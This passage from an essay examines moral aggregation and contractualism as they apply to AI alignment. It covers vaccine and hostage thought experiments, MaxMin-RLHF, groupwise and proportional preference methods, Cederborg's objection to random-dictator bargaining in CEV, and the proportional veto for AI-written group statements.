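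The same happens with the chatbot if 100 questions each harm a different user. Each user gains 1 point 99 times and loses 50 once, so the popular responses leave everyone 49 points better off than the neutral ones. If the same user loses every time, that user ends up 5,000 points worse off and the other 99 gain 100 each. Parfit's argument is therefore strong when losses rotate and people survive to enjoy their later gains, but it doesn't justify the popular responses to someone who always loses or who dies because of the first bad response.

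Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, combines repetition with risk. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates the argument with "a zillion" people, but a billion will do:

1. You can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody else dies. This seems permissible, since people take such risks whenever they drive to fetch someone an aspirin.
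2. You can cure a billion headaches with one snap, but a random member of another billion people will die. Anyone who thinks that headaches cannot outweigh a death must say that this is wrong.
3. You walk down a corridor past a billion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else a ticket in a lottery with a billion tickets. At the end, the holder of the winning ticket dies.

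Each press in the corridor seems just like the permissible snap, but pressing every button has the same result as the forbidden one.

Wu replies that the argument relies on the doubtful assumption that if each choice in a series is permissible, then so is the whole series, and therefore so is choosing the final outcome directly. Suppose you have no preference between coffee and tea, even if one of them comes with a dollar. On Monday you choose plain tea over coffee with a dollar, and on Tuesday you choose plain coffee over tea with a dollar. Both choices are reasonable, but together they give you one tea and one coffee, and nobody who likes money would choose that outcome directly when they could have both drinks and two dollars.

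This reply works better for someone who makes choices one at a time than for a developer. A developer who sets a model's policy for a billion conversations makes a single choice, like the snap that cures a billion headaches. If that choice is wrong, the developer has to forbid the policy even when each response would have been permissible by itself.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more broadly that many supposed alternatives to aggregation are themselves forms of aggregation. Most unintended harm comes from ordinary activities that carry some risk to others, and Fried argues that the remaining alternatives would rule out all action if we applied them to these activities.

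### Limited aggregation

Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would not let any number of very minor harms outweigh a death. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) proposes a principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, to explain both judgments. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out how it works. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Under the principle, we should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims.

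Hart writes in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that Voorhoeve ignores weak claims because it would be wrong for me to prefer saving my own finger to saving your life. On this view, my finger should not count against your life even when many other people are in my position.

Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Gains of 1 are then irrelevant against the chatbot user's loss of 50, so the popular response is wrong however many people like it. If the loss were only 4, gains of 1 would count, and 99 of them would outweigh it. Unlike the developer's fixed limit of 10 points, this threshold rises with the size of the loss. It also creates a sudden jump, because six gains of 10 outweigh a loss of 50 but a billion gains of 9.9 do not.

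Horton's 2018 objection concerns what happens when decisions combine. Hart restates it with four groups of patients. In this example, one death matters as much as two cases of paraplegia, one case of paraplegia as much as two lost limbs, and one lost limb as much as two lost fingers. Lost fingers are relevant when weighed against lost limbs or paraplegia, but not against death.

| Choice | Whom to save | Reason |
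|---|---|---|
| One death or five lost limbs | Five limbs | Four limbs already match a death |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 lost fingers | 1,000 fingers | 400 fingers already match the paraplegia |
| One death or 1,000 lost fingers | One death | Fingers are irrelevant to death |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or five lost limbs | 100 cases of paraplegia | They match 200 limbs |

Suppose a hospital must save either the dying patient and the 100 people facing paraplegia, or the people facing the loss of five limbs and 1,000 fingers. The top two rows imply that it should save the second group, but the bottom two imply that it should save the first, so no version of limited aggregation can be consistent with both pairs.

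Hart thinks the hospital should save the dying patient and the 100 people facing paraplegia. The dying patient's claim outweighs the claims about fingers on their own, and it would be absurd for that to change when 100 cases of paraplegia are added to the patient's side and only five lost limbs to the other. This implies that two groups can each win against their own opponents but lose when combined. Hart accepts this and compares claims to footballers. A team whose players are each better than their opposite numbers can still lose, because players affect how well others play. In the same way, the presence of someone who may die makes the claims about fingers irrelevant.

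The comparison makes the result less strange, but a developer could still reach one verdict by judging a model's policy topic by topic and the opposite verdict by judging all the topics together. Limited aggregation therefore needs a rule for what counts as one decision.

### A vaccine that kills an unknown few

All these views become harder to apply when nobody knows who will lose. Johann Frick's example of three vaccines, described in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), shows why. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of the vaccines. Let full health be worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0.

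| Vaccine | Effect | Lowest expected value for any child | Lowest value any child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Each child independently has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying | 9.99 | Almost certainly 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 children whom we can identify die and the others stay healthy | 0 | 0 |

Vaccines 2 and 3 each kill 1,000 children on average. An ex ante contractualist compares people's complaints about their prospects, and so ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last. An ex post contractualist compares complaints about how people end up, and so chooses vaccine 1, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later abandoned it, crediting Frick.

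Frick defends vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time. If Ann were the only patient, we would choose vaccine 2 for her, since 9.99 is more than 8. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew. We could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 was certain to kill.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject this defence. In their main example, a stranger, Teresa, can give two children, Adam and Bill, one of two medicines to prevent blindness. The safe medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight, valued at 0.8 each. The risky one gives one child perfect sight, valued at 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65. Each child has an equal chance of either outcome, so the risky medicine has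 the higher expected value for both, 0.825. But Teresa knows that it will leave one child badly off while improving the sight of the other. If she gives enough priority to the worse-off child, she would reject the risky medicine once she learned which child that would be, whether Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should reject it even before she knows.

They accept that the argument does not apply if Adam is the only patient, because full information would then sometimes favour the risky medicine. They also allow that an equal chance of the better outcome might make the risky medicine fairer, although the chance is worth nothing to the child who loses. Their principle, read strictly, does not settle the choice between vaccines 1 and 2. It applies only when full information would favour the same option in every possible case, and there is a chance, less than 1 in $10^{434}$,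 that vaccine 2 would kill nobody.

Whether a person may reject what is best overall also depends on their role. In 2009 a US task force advised against routine breast-cancer screening for women in their forties, because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one woman should follow her expected interests. They argue that public officials must also consider how health is distributed, and should not treat a small expected gain for everybody as sufficient. A chatbot advising one user is in a position like the doctor's, while the company that chooses its policy for all users is closer to the task force.

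### Losers who are already fixed

An ex ante view permits many policies that maximise a total, since a small risk of a severe loss is often worth taking for a likely gain. It would permit the popular chatbot response if each of the 100 users were equally likely to be the one harmed, but not if we knew which user would lose 50, because that user would then face a certain loss.

Cases are difficult when the loser is already fixed but unknown. Rüger imagines a version of vaccine 3 in which tests have found the 1,000 children it cannot help, but a computer failure has destroyed the records. For all anyone knows, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, so Frick's view permits the vaccine. If a technician restored the records, Frick's view would forbid the vaccine, even though the same children would die in both cases.

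In another of Rüger's examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weak. You must let the villain shoot either at the weak box, which kills the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which leaves those hostages permanently disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist would save her. If the boxes are opaque, the expected value for each hostage is

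$$\tfrac{25}{26}\times10\approx9.62\quad\text{if the villain shoots at the weak box}$$

$$\tfrac{25}{26}\times9.5+\tfrac{1}{26}\times10\approx9.52\quad\text{if the villain shoots at the others}$$

Once the glass is painted, an ex ante contractualist like Frick must let the villain kill the person in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why the paint should make this difference, and concludes that contractualists need an improved ex post view.

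A person's prospects depend on how we describe that person. "Zeta" has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, but "the hostage in the weak box" is certain to be there. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is incomplete for this kind of reason. The more promising way of completing it requires a policy to improve people's prospects however we describe them, which shooting at the weak box does not do.

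Steuwer reaches a similar result by using objective chances instead of our own uncertainty, in a series of cases from Michael Otsuka. In each, the government can stop a disaster in a way that costs one Florida resident, Bob Johnson, a leg. Or it can choose a method that puts 40 million Californians at risk:

- **Dust:** a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic trait. Nobody knows who that is.
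- **Wheel:** a giant roulette wheel will kill exactly one Californian, truly at random.
- **Guns:** each Californian independently has a 1 in 40 million chance of being shot dead. There is a 63% chance that at least one will die.

Steuwer says that in Dust a definite person already faces certain death, and that this person's complaint outweighs Bob's even though we cannot name them. In Wheel, nobody faces more than a tiny chance of death, so Steuwer would allow the government to use it and save Bob's leg. Otsuka finds this unacceptable, because somebody is still certain to die for the sake of a leg. Rüger had earlier raised another doubt, that the physical world may contain no objective chances of this kind.

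Steuwer's distinction is still useful for AI systems. A medical assistant that always fails on one rare disease resembles Dust, because the patients who have the disease are definite people and it is certain to fail them whenever they ask about it. A model that gives one bad response in a hundred at random, to any user, is closer to Guns. The two can have the same average score, but the patients can object that they never had the good prospects that others had under the policy. A developer who could easily find out who these patients are has no excuse for not knowing. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue, Teresa could not justify a bad result to Bill by her ignorance if the information had been freely available to her.

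### What someone injured by a driverless car can object to

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or 18 for every 100 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). The people in those 18 crashes could mostly be different from the people in the 100, so some of them would have been safe if humans had been driving.

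If driverless cars reduce everyone's risk, they easily pass an ex ante test. They also do better than vaccine 2 on an ex post test, because the alternative to vaccine 2 was a vaccine that killed nobody, while the alternative to driverless cars is human drivers, who also kill people. The worst complaint on each side is then the same, so we can choose the option with fewer victims. Full information would not change this, because we would still be choosing between 18 crashes and 100. An injured person therefore cannot reject driverless cars merely because they would have been unhurt without them.

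A strict ex post view would forbid ordinary driving speeds for both human-driven and driverless cars. If every car drove at walking pace, everyone's journeys would take longer but almost nobody would die in a crash, and no individual's delay is as bad as a death. Fried warns about this kind of result.

An injured person has a better objection if the risk is uneven. Suppose wheelchair users are 1% of the people at risk, human drivers endanger everyone equally, and driverless cars double the danger to wheelchair users. The average risk still falls by 82% if the danger to everyone else falls by about 84%. A wheelchair user could object that the cars had made the roads more dangerous for people like them, and the lower average would not answer that objection. Comparing the cars with the average driver can also mislead a passenger who drives unusually carefully. Someone with a tenth of the average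 crash rate would increase their own risk by 80% by letting the car drive, although they would still benefit if other people did so.

Even if its cars are much safer than human drivers, the company also can't use that comparison to excuse a defect it could fix. Suppose a known sensor fault injures ten people a year and a repair would add a few cents to each fare. The relevant alternative is now the same car with a working sensor. Each victim's injury is far worse than paying a few extra cents is for any passenger, so the victims could reject the decision to leave the fault alone. If a crash had no such avoidable cause, the injured person could still reasonably ask for compensation from those who benefit from the cars.

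### Contractualism in AI alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues bring contractualist ideas into AI alignment by seeking agreement on norms and principles. They would have developers collect people's judgments about these. Annotators now usually report which response they prefer, all things considered, even when developers want to know whether a response follows a particular norm, such as being harmless. Because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the norms to suit each system's role, they favour many systems over a single powerful one fitted to the preferences of all humanity. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* stays closer to Scanlon by including rules for individual objections.

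An agreement reached in advance can be unfair to people whose problems nobody foresaw. Negotiators who know only that a medical assistant will answer 99% of questions well might accept it, and so might a patient who has not yet developed a rare disease that the assistant handles badly. To weigh that patient's later complaint fairly, the negotiators would have to ask before agreeing who was likely to receive the bad answers and how badly those answers could harm them.

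## Aggregation rules that protect minorities and single persons

A developer who thinks averages neglect some people can combine preferences with a different rule. The rule might favour the worst-off group, serve several groups at once, let people decide their own affairs, or give minorities a veto.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to protect minorities in RLHF. It first shows how much pooling distorts a small group's preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. A reward model that fits this figure understates the majority's preference for A by 16 percentage points and overstates the minority's by 64.

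They proved a general version of this. Let $\eta$ be a group's share of the annotators, $\phi$ the parameters of a reward model that fits everyone's comparisons, and $\phi_u$ the parameters that fit the group's own. Then

$$\|\phi-\phi_u\|\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

where $D$ limits the size of the features from which the model computes its scores, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. If there are only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences. From this they derived a lower bound on how far a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of the group's ideal policy. More data cannot close the gap while a single reward represents everyone, so they call this an impossibility result. It does not rule out a single policy that serves both groups well, and their method looks for one:

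1. Start with a fixed number of reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Refit each reward model to its own annotators' choices, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Train the language model. At every step, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the policy to raise that group's reward.

The last step aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

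where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. This is Rawls's rule of choosing what is best for the worst-off, with groups in place of people.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones. The researchers then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

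The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

| Group | Ordinary RLHF, equal numbers | Ordinary RLHF, ten to one | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, majority | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| Pair 1, minority | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Pair 2, majority | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Pair 2, minority | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
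| Pair 3, majority | 55.9% | 56.0% | 57.8% |
| Pair 3, minority | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

MaxMin raised the minority's figure by 10 to 15 points compared with ordinary RLHF at a majority-to-minority ratio of ten to one. But its reward models learned from equal numbers of both groups, so ordinary RLHF with equal numbers is a fairer comparison, and there the minority gained only 2 to 8 points. The majority lost almost nothing, since its best result under ordinary RLHF, at any ratio tested, was at most about one point higher than under MaxMin. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

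A more basic problem is that the method compares how well off different groups are, which annotators' choices do not reveal. If a developer added 10 to every score in one group's reward model, the model would predict the same choices. But training would treat the group as better off and might stop helping it.

If developers could measure benefits on a common scale, the rule would require keeping the grant information in the Pell Grant example, even if low-income students were only 4% of users. It would also do so if omitting the information reduced each of these students' benefit by only a hundredth of a point.

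The same rule can apply to individuals when there are few of them. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes how a language model can write one statement for a group by seeking the best outcome for the group's least satisfied member.

### Different responses for overlapping groups

A chatbot with user accounts could show the grant information to students who need it and other content to the rest. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth present a method that uses what a chatbot knows about its users to serve many groups at once, even if the groups overlap.

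If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning separately for each. But a user who is both a parent and over 60 would have two policies, which may conflict. Treating every combination of groups as a separate group avoids this, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any data.

The new method keeps one distribution of responses per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of all their groups' distributions. After each comparison, it shifts those distributions towards the winning response. It also gives more weight to a group whose distribution did better than the mixture. The final policy is the average of the policies from every round.

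The main guarantee is that, with high probability, no fixed distribution of responses within the drift limit can beat the learned policy by much, on average, in any group. This holds for all the groups at once. As comparisons accumulate, every group therefore gets the same protection that Nash learning gives the whole population. If users choose as reliably as assumed earlier ($\beta=4.6$), each group gets at least 43% of the average benefit it would get from its own best fixed distribution. This minimum rises towards 100% if nearly all the group's members share a favourite response that the drift limit allows.

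Small groups need more data in total. Let $T$ be the number of comparisons, one per user, and $p$ the group's share of users. The margin by which a rival could beat the policy within the group is at most

$$8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{Tp}}+\frac{8RH}{Tp}$$

where $R$ grows with the number of possible responses and $H$ grows very slowly with the number of groups and comparisons. What matters most is $Tp$, the expected number of comparisons from the group's own members. Suppose there are four responses and six groups, with the same limit on drift as in the coffee study below. To guarantee with 95% confidence that no rival wins by more than 55% to 45%, a developer needs about 190,000 comparisons from a group's members. For a group that makes up 1% of users, that means collecting about 20 million comparisons overall.

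These are worst-case figures, and the method did well with far less data in a test on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person in the training set and measured benefit using the ratings of people outside it. They compared six overlapping groups, which were everyone and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The distortion for the worst-served group in each run averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the benefit of its own best mix of coffees with the new method, compared with 78% with Nash learning.

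Choosing a coffee at random, without any training, scored 1.12. Nash learning raised the average benefit for the population, but several groups would have been better off with the random choice. The study was exploratory, and the researchers picked the groups after looking at some of the ratings.

The guarantee protects each group's average, not every member. In the example of 100 chatbot users, suppose the person who loses 50 points belongs to a group of 60. The popular response gives this group an average of (59 − 50)/60 = 0.15 points, so it is better for the group than the neutral response. A policy can therefore match the group's best option and still harm that user. The developer must also list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, so a student who never mentions money may not see the grant information.

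### Answers in proportion to their supporters

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that doesn't require anyone to identify groups. They object to RLHF and Nash learning because a tiny shift in opinion can completely reverse the trained policy when people are almost evenly split.

They propose that a response's probability should reflect how many people like it best. If a share $w(y)$ of people rank response $y$ first, the policy must satisfy

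$$\frac{\pi(y)}{w(y)}\ge\alpha\quad\text{for every } y \text{ that somebody ranks first}$$

The proportions match perfectly when $\alpha=1$. The random dictatorship rule achieves this by picking a person at random and producing that person's favourite response.

However, pairwise comparisons do not show how many people rank each option first. If half of people rank three colours red, green, blue and the other half rank them blue, green, red, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them green, red, blue and half rank them blue, red, green, but then nobody ranks red first. Kim and colleagues therefore work with the largest share of people who could rank each response first. That share cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate, because everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival. The method gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate.

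In the earlier example, three people ranked the colours blue, red, green and two ranked them red, green, blue. Blue's lowest win rate is 60%, red's is 40% and green's is 0. The policy outputs blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching the share of people who ranked each colour first. If every pair of colours splits 50–50, each colour gets a third, so each half's favourite appears a third of the time when it should appear half the time.

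Proportional answers please fewer people on average. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, recommendations from RLHF beat a random film in 77.8% of comparisons but never included some people's favourites. The proportional method won 59.9% of comparisons and gave every film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first-place rankings. A setting in the method lets developers move between the two results, but they can't have both in full, because a rule that always picks the majority's choice leaves no probability for anyone else's favourite.

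The fairness of random dictatorship is visible in the totals, but an individual may not notice it. In the Pell Grant example with 20% low-income users, it would show the grant information in a random 20% of conversations. A low-income student would miss the information four times out of five, while a fifth of the richer users would see it for no reason. If 1% of people most wanted a cruel answer, random dictatorship would also give that answer to 1% of users.

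### Control over one's own affairs

None of these rules gives a person the final say on anything, even matters that hardly concern anyone else. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that giving people even a little control of this kind can conflict with doing what everybody prefers.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

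| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person may decide whether to read the book or leave it unread.

1. Between "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it", the choice is Prude's, so nobody should read it.
2. Between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it", the choice is Lewd's, so Lewd should read it.
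3. Between "Prude reads it" and "Lewd reads it", both people prefer that Prude reads it.

Whichever option we pick, we therefore either override one person's right or choose something that both people like less than an available alternative.

The theorem covers any rule that must work for all possible preferences, respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide between some pair of options. Suppose Ann decides between $x$ and $y$, and Bob between $z$ and $w$. Ann prefers $x$ to $y$, Bob prefers $z$ to $w$, and everyone prefers $w$ to $x$ and $y$ to $z$. Then $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$, $z$ beats $w$, and $w$ beats $x$, so every option is again beaten by another. If the two pairs share an option, the cycle is shorter, as in the book example.

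One solution, which Allan Gibbard argued for, is that people should lose a right when using it would backfire. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less, so Prude loses the right to refuse and reads the book. Sen preferred to limit the force of unanimous preferences. If we ignore each person's wishes about what the other reads, Lewd can read the book.

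Robert Nozick thought rights should not enter into a ranking at all. On this view, people first settle their own affairs, and society chooses only among the options that remain. Lewd still reads the book, although both Lewd and Prude would prefer that Prude read it instead. They could sign a contract to arrange this, but someone would have to check that Prude was really reading.

The conflict also disappears if either person cares more about their own reading than about the other's. Most people probably care more about many of their own chatbot's settings, such as its tone, than about other people's, so developers can often let users choose these settings without making everyone worse off.

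### Cederborg's objection to a random dictator

Other people's wishes about us matter more when an AI is powerful enough to carry them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection. Since people might still disagree, one version has a parliament in which each person has a delegate. Nick Bostrom had suggested such a parliament in 2009 for weighing moral theories against each other. The delegates bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome, although no draw takes place. Without this assumption, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

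If bargaining fails, the delegates therefore expect a random dictatorship. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to people who sincerely want others to suffer. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a population in which 1% want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let heaven be worth 1 to each of the other 99%, and let nothing at all be worth 0. If those 99% agree on what heaven is, a random dictatorship is worth

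$$0.99\times1+0.01\times(-100)=0.99-1.00=-0.01$$

to each of them. They would be better off accepting nothing, so the 1% can demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell.

More generally, if a share $p$ of people want a hell $h$ times as bad as heaven is good, the others prefer nothing to a random dictatorship whenever

$$p>\frac{1}{1+h}$$

One sadist among five people is enough if the harm is more than four times as bad as the best outcome is good. If it is a million times as bad, about one in a million is enough.

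A group also gains more influence the crueler its wishes are. If the 1% wanted a hell only 50 times as bad, the random dictatorship would be worth 0.49 to the others, and they would reject any deal that gave them less. In Cederborg's own example, the fanatics believe that heretics deserve punishment, so resources alone would not satisfy them. The other delegates can avoid the risk of the worst possible punishment only by voting for a milder one, which may still be horrific. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to use a random dictatorship as the starting point for bargaining.

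Cederborg thinks the parliament is one example of a wider problem. An AI that takes its goals from billions of people will adopt preferences about any one of them, say Steve, and Steve will have almost no influence over which ones. Cederborg proposes requiring that every person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. This would not guarantee safety, but Cederborg argues that almost anyone should reject a proposal without it, and that no AI that can be described as doing what a group wants can meet it.

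One way to meet the requirement would be to change the parliament's rules so that a preference about Steve counted only if it came from concern for his well-being or if he approved of counting it. In Yudkowsky's example, the wish for a hell would no longer count, so the other 99% would have no reason to give in.

This resembles Sen's solution to the book problem, with an exception for consent. If Prude and Lewd both approved of counting each other's wishes, Prude could read the book, which they both prefer. But the part about well-being is open to interpretation. Prude might believe that the book would corrupt Lewd, and want to keep it from Lewd for that reason. The outcome would then depend on whose idea of Lewd's well-being the AI used.

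People who commented on Cederborg's posts raised several objections:

- **Fanatics may not matter much.** One commenter thought that true fanatics are rare, and that people who call for eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Cederborg replied that the rules would still reward whoever most wanted to hurt others, even in a population without religious fanatics.
- **Developers could exclude fanatics.** This would be simpler, but the commenter who suggested it noted that excluding people makes it harder to agree on a goal for the AI. Cederborg objected that Steve would still have no say over the preferences that remained.
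- **Threats should not work.** Another commenter argued that a well-designed version of CEV should give people nothing for threatening harm. But the fanatics are not bluffing to get a better deal. They really want the punishment.
- **Nobody will build such an AI.** Governments with armies would accept a deal only if it suited them better than acting alone, and some commenters expect the first powerful systems to follow instructions instead. Cederborg answered that the people in charge of such a system might later use it to build one that acts for all humanity.

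The objection to random dictatorship seems decisive however many fanatics there are, because a fair bargaining procedure should not reward people for wanting others to suffer. Cederborg's own requirement is harder to apply because, as Cederborg concedes, it will often be unclear whether a proposal meets it. Cederborg considers it useful mainly for rejecting proposals that clearly do not.

### The proportional veto

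A veto could protect minorities without giving them power to impose anything on others. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed one that grows with a group's size, so that 30% of voters can block 30% of the options. More exactly, a group $S$ of $n$ voters blocks an option $c$ if all its members prefer the same set $B$ of options to $c$, and

$$\text{share of options in } B\ >\ 1-\frac{|S|}{n}$$

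The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core. With a finite list of options, there is always at least one.

In the example of five people choosing a colour, two people can block an option if they both prefer more than 60% of the options to it. The two who rank blue last prefer red and green to it, which is 67% of the options, so they block blue. The three who rank green last block green, which leaves red. Without green, the two would prefer only 50% of the options to blue, so they could not block it. The three who prefer blue would block red, and blue would win.

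To block an option together, members of a group must agree on what they would prefer instead. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose one voter ranks three options $a, b, c$ and another ranks them $c, b, a$. Under Moulin's rule, each voter blocks their last choice and $b$ survives. If the two voters could also block $b$ together because each prefers some other option, no option would survive.

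*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies the proportional veto to statements that AI systems write for groups of people. One such system, the Habermas machine, turns the members' opinions into candidate statements and selects one with the Schulze method, a voting rule that tends to follow the majority. Suppose a language model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method selects the insulting statement if a slight majority prefers it to the neutral ones. Under the proportional veto, any minority larger than 1% can block it by agreeing that the other 99 are better.

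A language model can write practically endless statements, so the researchers measure a set of statements by how often the model would produce one of them. They also add a tolerance $\epsilon$. A group must prefer more than $1-|S|/n+\epsilon$ of the model's possible output to a statement in order to block it. Their procedure for finding a statement that no group blocks is simple:

1. Have the model write a large number of statements.
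2. Pick a random person and remove the remaining statement that this person likes least.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

To see why it works, suppose a group of the people picked all prefer every statement in a set $B$ to the final one. Each of them removed a statement while the final one was still available, so each removed a statement they liked less than the final one, which cannot be in $B$. A larger group therefore means more statements outside $B$, and $B$ is always too small for the group to block the winner. Chooi and colleagues prove that with enough random people and statements, this also holds for the whole population, within the tolerance.

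The number of statements required does not depend on the size of the population, but for a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 10,800. No one would read thousands of statements to find the worst, so a developer would probably have to predict people's preferences with a model, as the Habermas machine already does for some of its choices. In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the procedure found statements that almost no group would block, whereas the Schulze method sometimes chose much more divisive ones. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground also did well, unless the model was poorly suited to the population.

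The result depends on which options people can choose from. In the Pell Grant example, the 20% of users with low incomes can block every response that omits the grant only if such responses make up less than 20% of what the model would write. If earlier training has taught the model to leave out the grant, nearly all its candidate responses will omit it, and the veto won't help. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

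A veto based on rankings can also block good options, because every ranking puts some option last. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* in which almost everyone approves of almost all the options, but the only option to survive the veto is one that nobody approves of. They therefore let a person help block an option only if that person finds it unacceptable. They also study a version in which options with more approval are harder to block.

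Dong and colleagues want to decide which options a society should permit, such as the responses a chatbot may give, and leave the final choice among them for later. Each permitted option must therefore be defensible on its own. Besides minority protection, they require that enough people approve of each option and that no clearly better one is available. In tests on five datasets, including elections and judgments about AI ethics, rules that could violate one of these requirements in theory also violated it in practice.

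Developers can also choose a weaker veto. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules between the proportional veto and one that gives majorities more power.

### Why a single person's veto vanishes

With $m$ options and $n$ voters, a group of $k$ people can block

$$\left\lceil\frac{mk}{n}\right\rceil-1$$

options, according to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023). The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For one person this is zero as soon as there are at least as many voters as options. The table shows what happens with 16 options.

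| Voters | Options that one person can block | Smallest group that can block one option |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 63 |
| 1.2 billion | 0 | 75,000,001 |

The proportional veto can therefore protect each member of a small committee, but not each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. With only 16 options, even minorities of millions could not veto any of them. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) shows that when $n$ voters with random rankings far outnumber the $m$ options, an option survives if fewer than $n/m$ people rank it last. On average, half of the options survive.

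Adding options does not help an individual much. Even with unlimited options, one person in a population of a million could block at most a millionth of them. The tolerance in the procedure for AI-written statements removes even this power, because only a group larger than a share $\epsilon$ of the population can block anything. To protect one person in a million, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.000001, and the formula would then require about 300 trillion statements.

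A rule also cannot simply give everyone a larger veto. Suppose any group of $s$ people could block more than a share $s/n$ of the options. If the population were divided into groups of that size, the groups could together block every option. For example, if each person could block 1% of the options, 100 people with different dislikes could block them all. Moulin proved that $s/n$ is the most a rule can allow if at least one option must always remain.

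The proportional veto also ignores what is at stake. A user whom a response would endanger has the same tiny share of the veto as one who dislikes its tone, whereas Scanlon's test would compare what each stands to lose.

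## Limits that hold for every case

A per-case constraint can protect a single person, such as the one chatbot user in 100 who would lose 50 points, whereas a voting rule protects people only if enough of them object. Researchers have trained language models under explicit safety limits, but most of these limits apply to an average.

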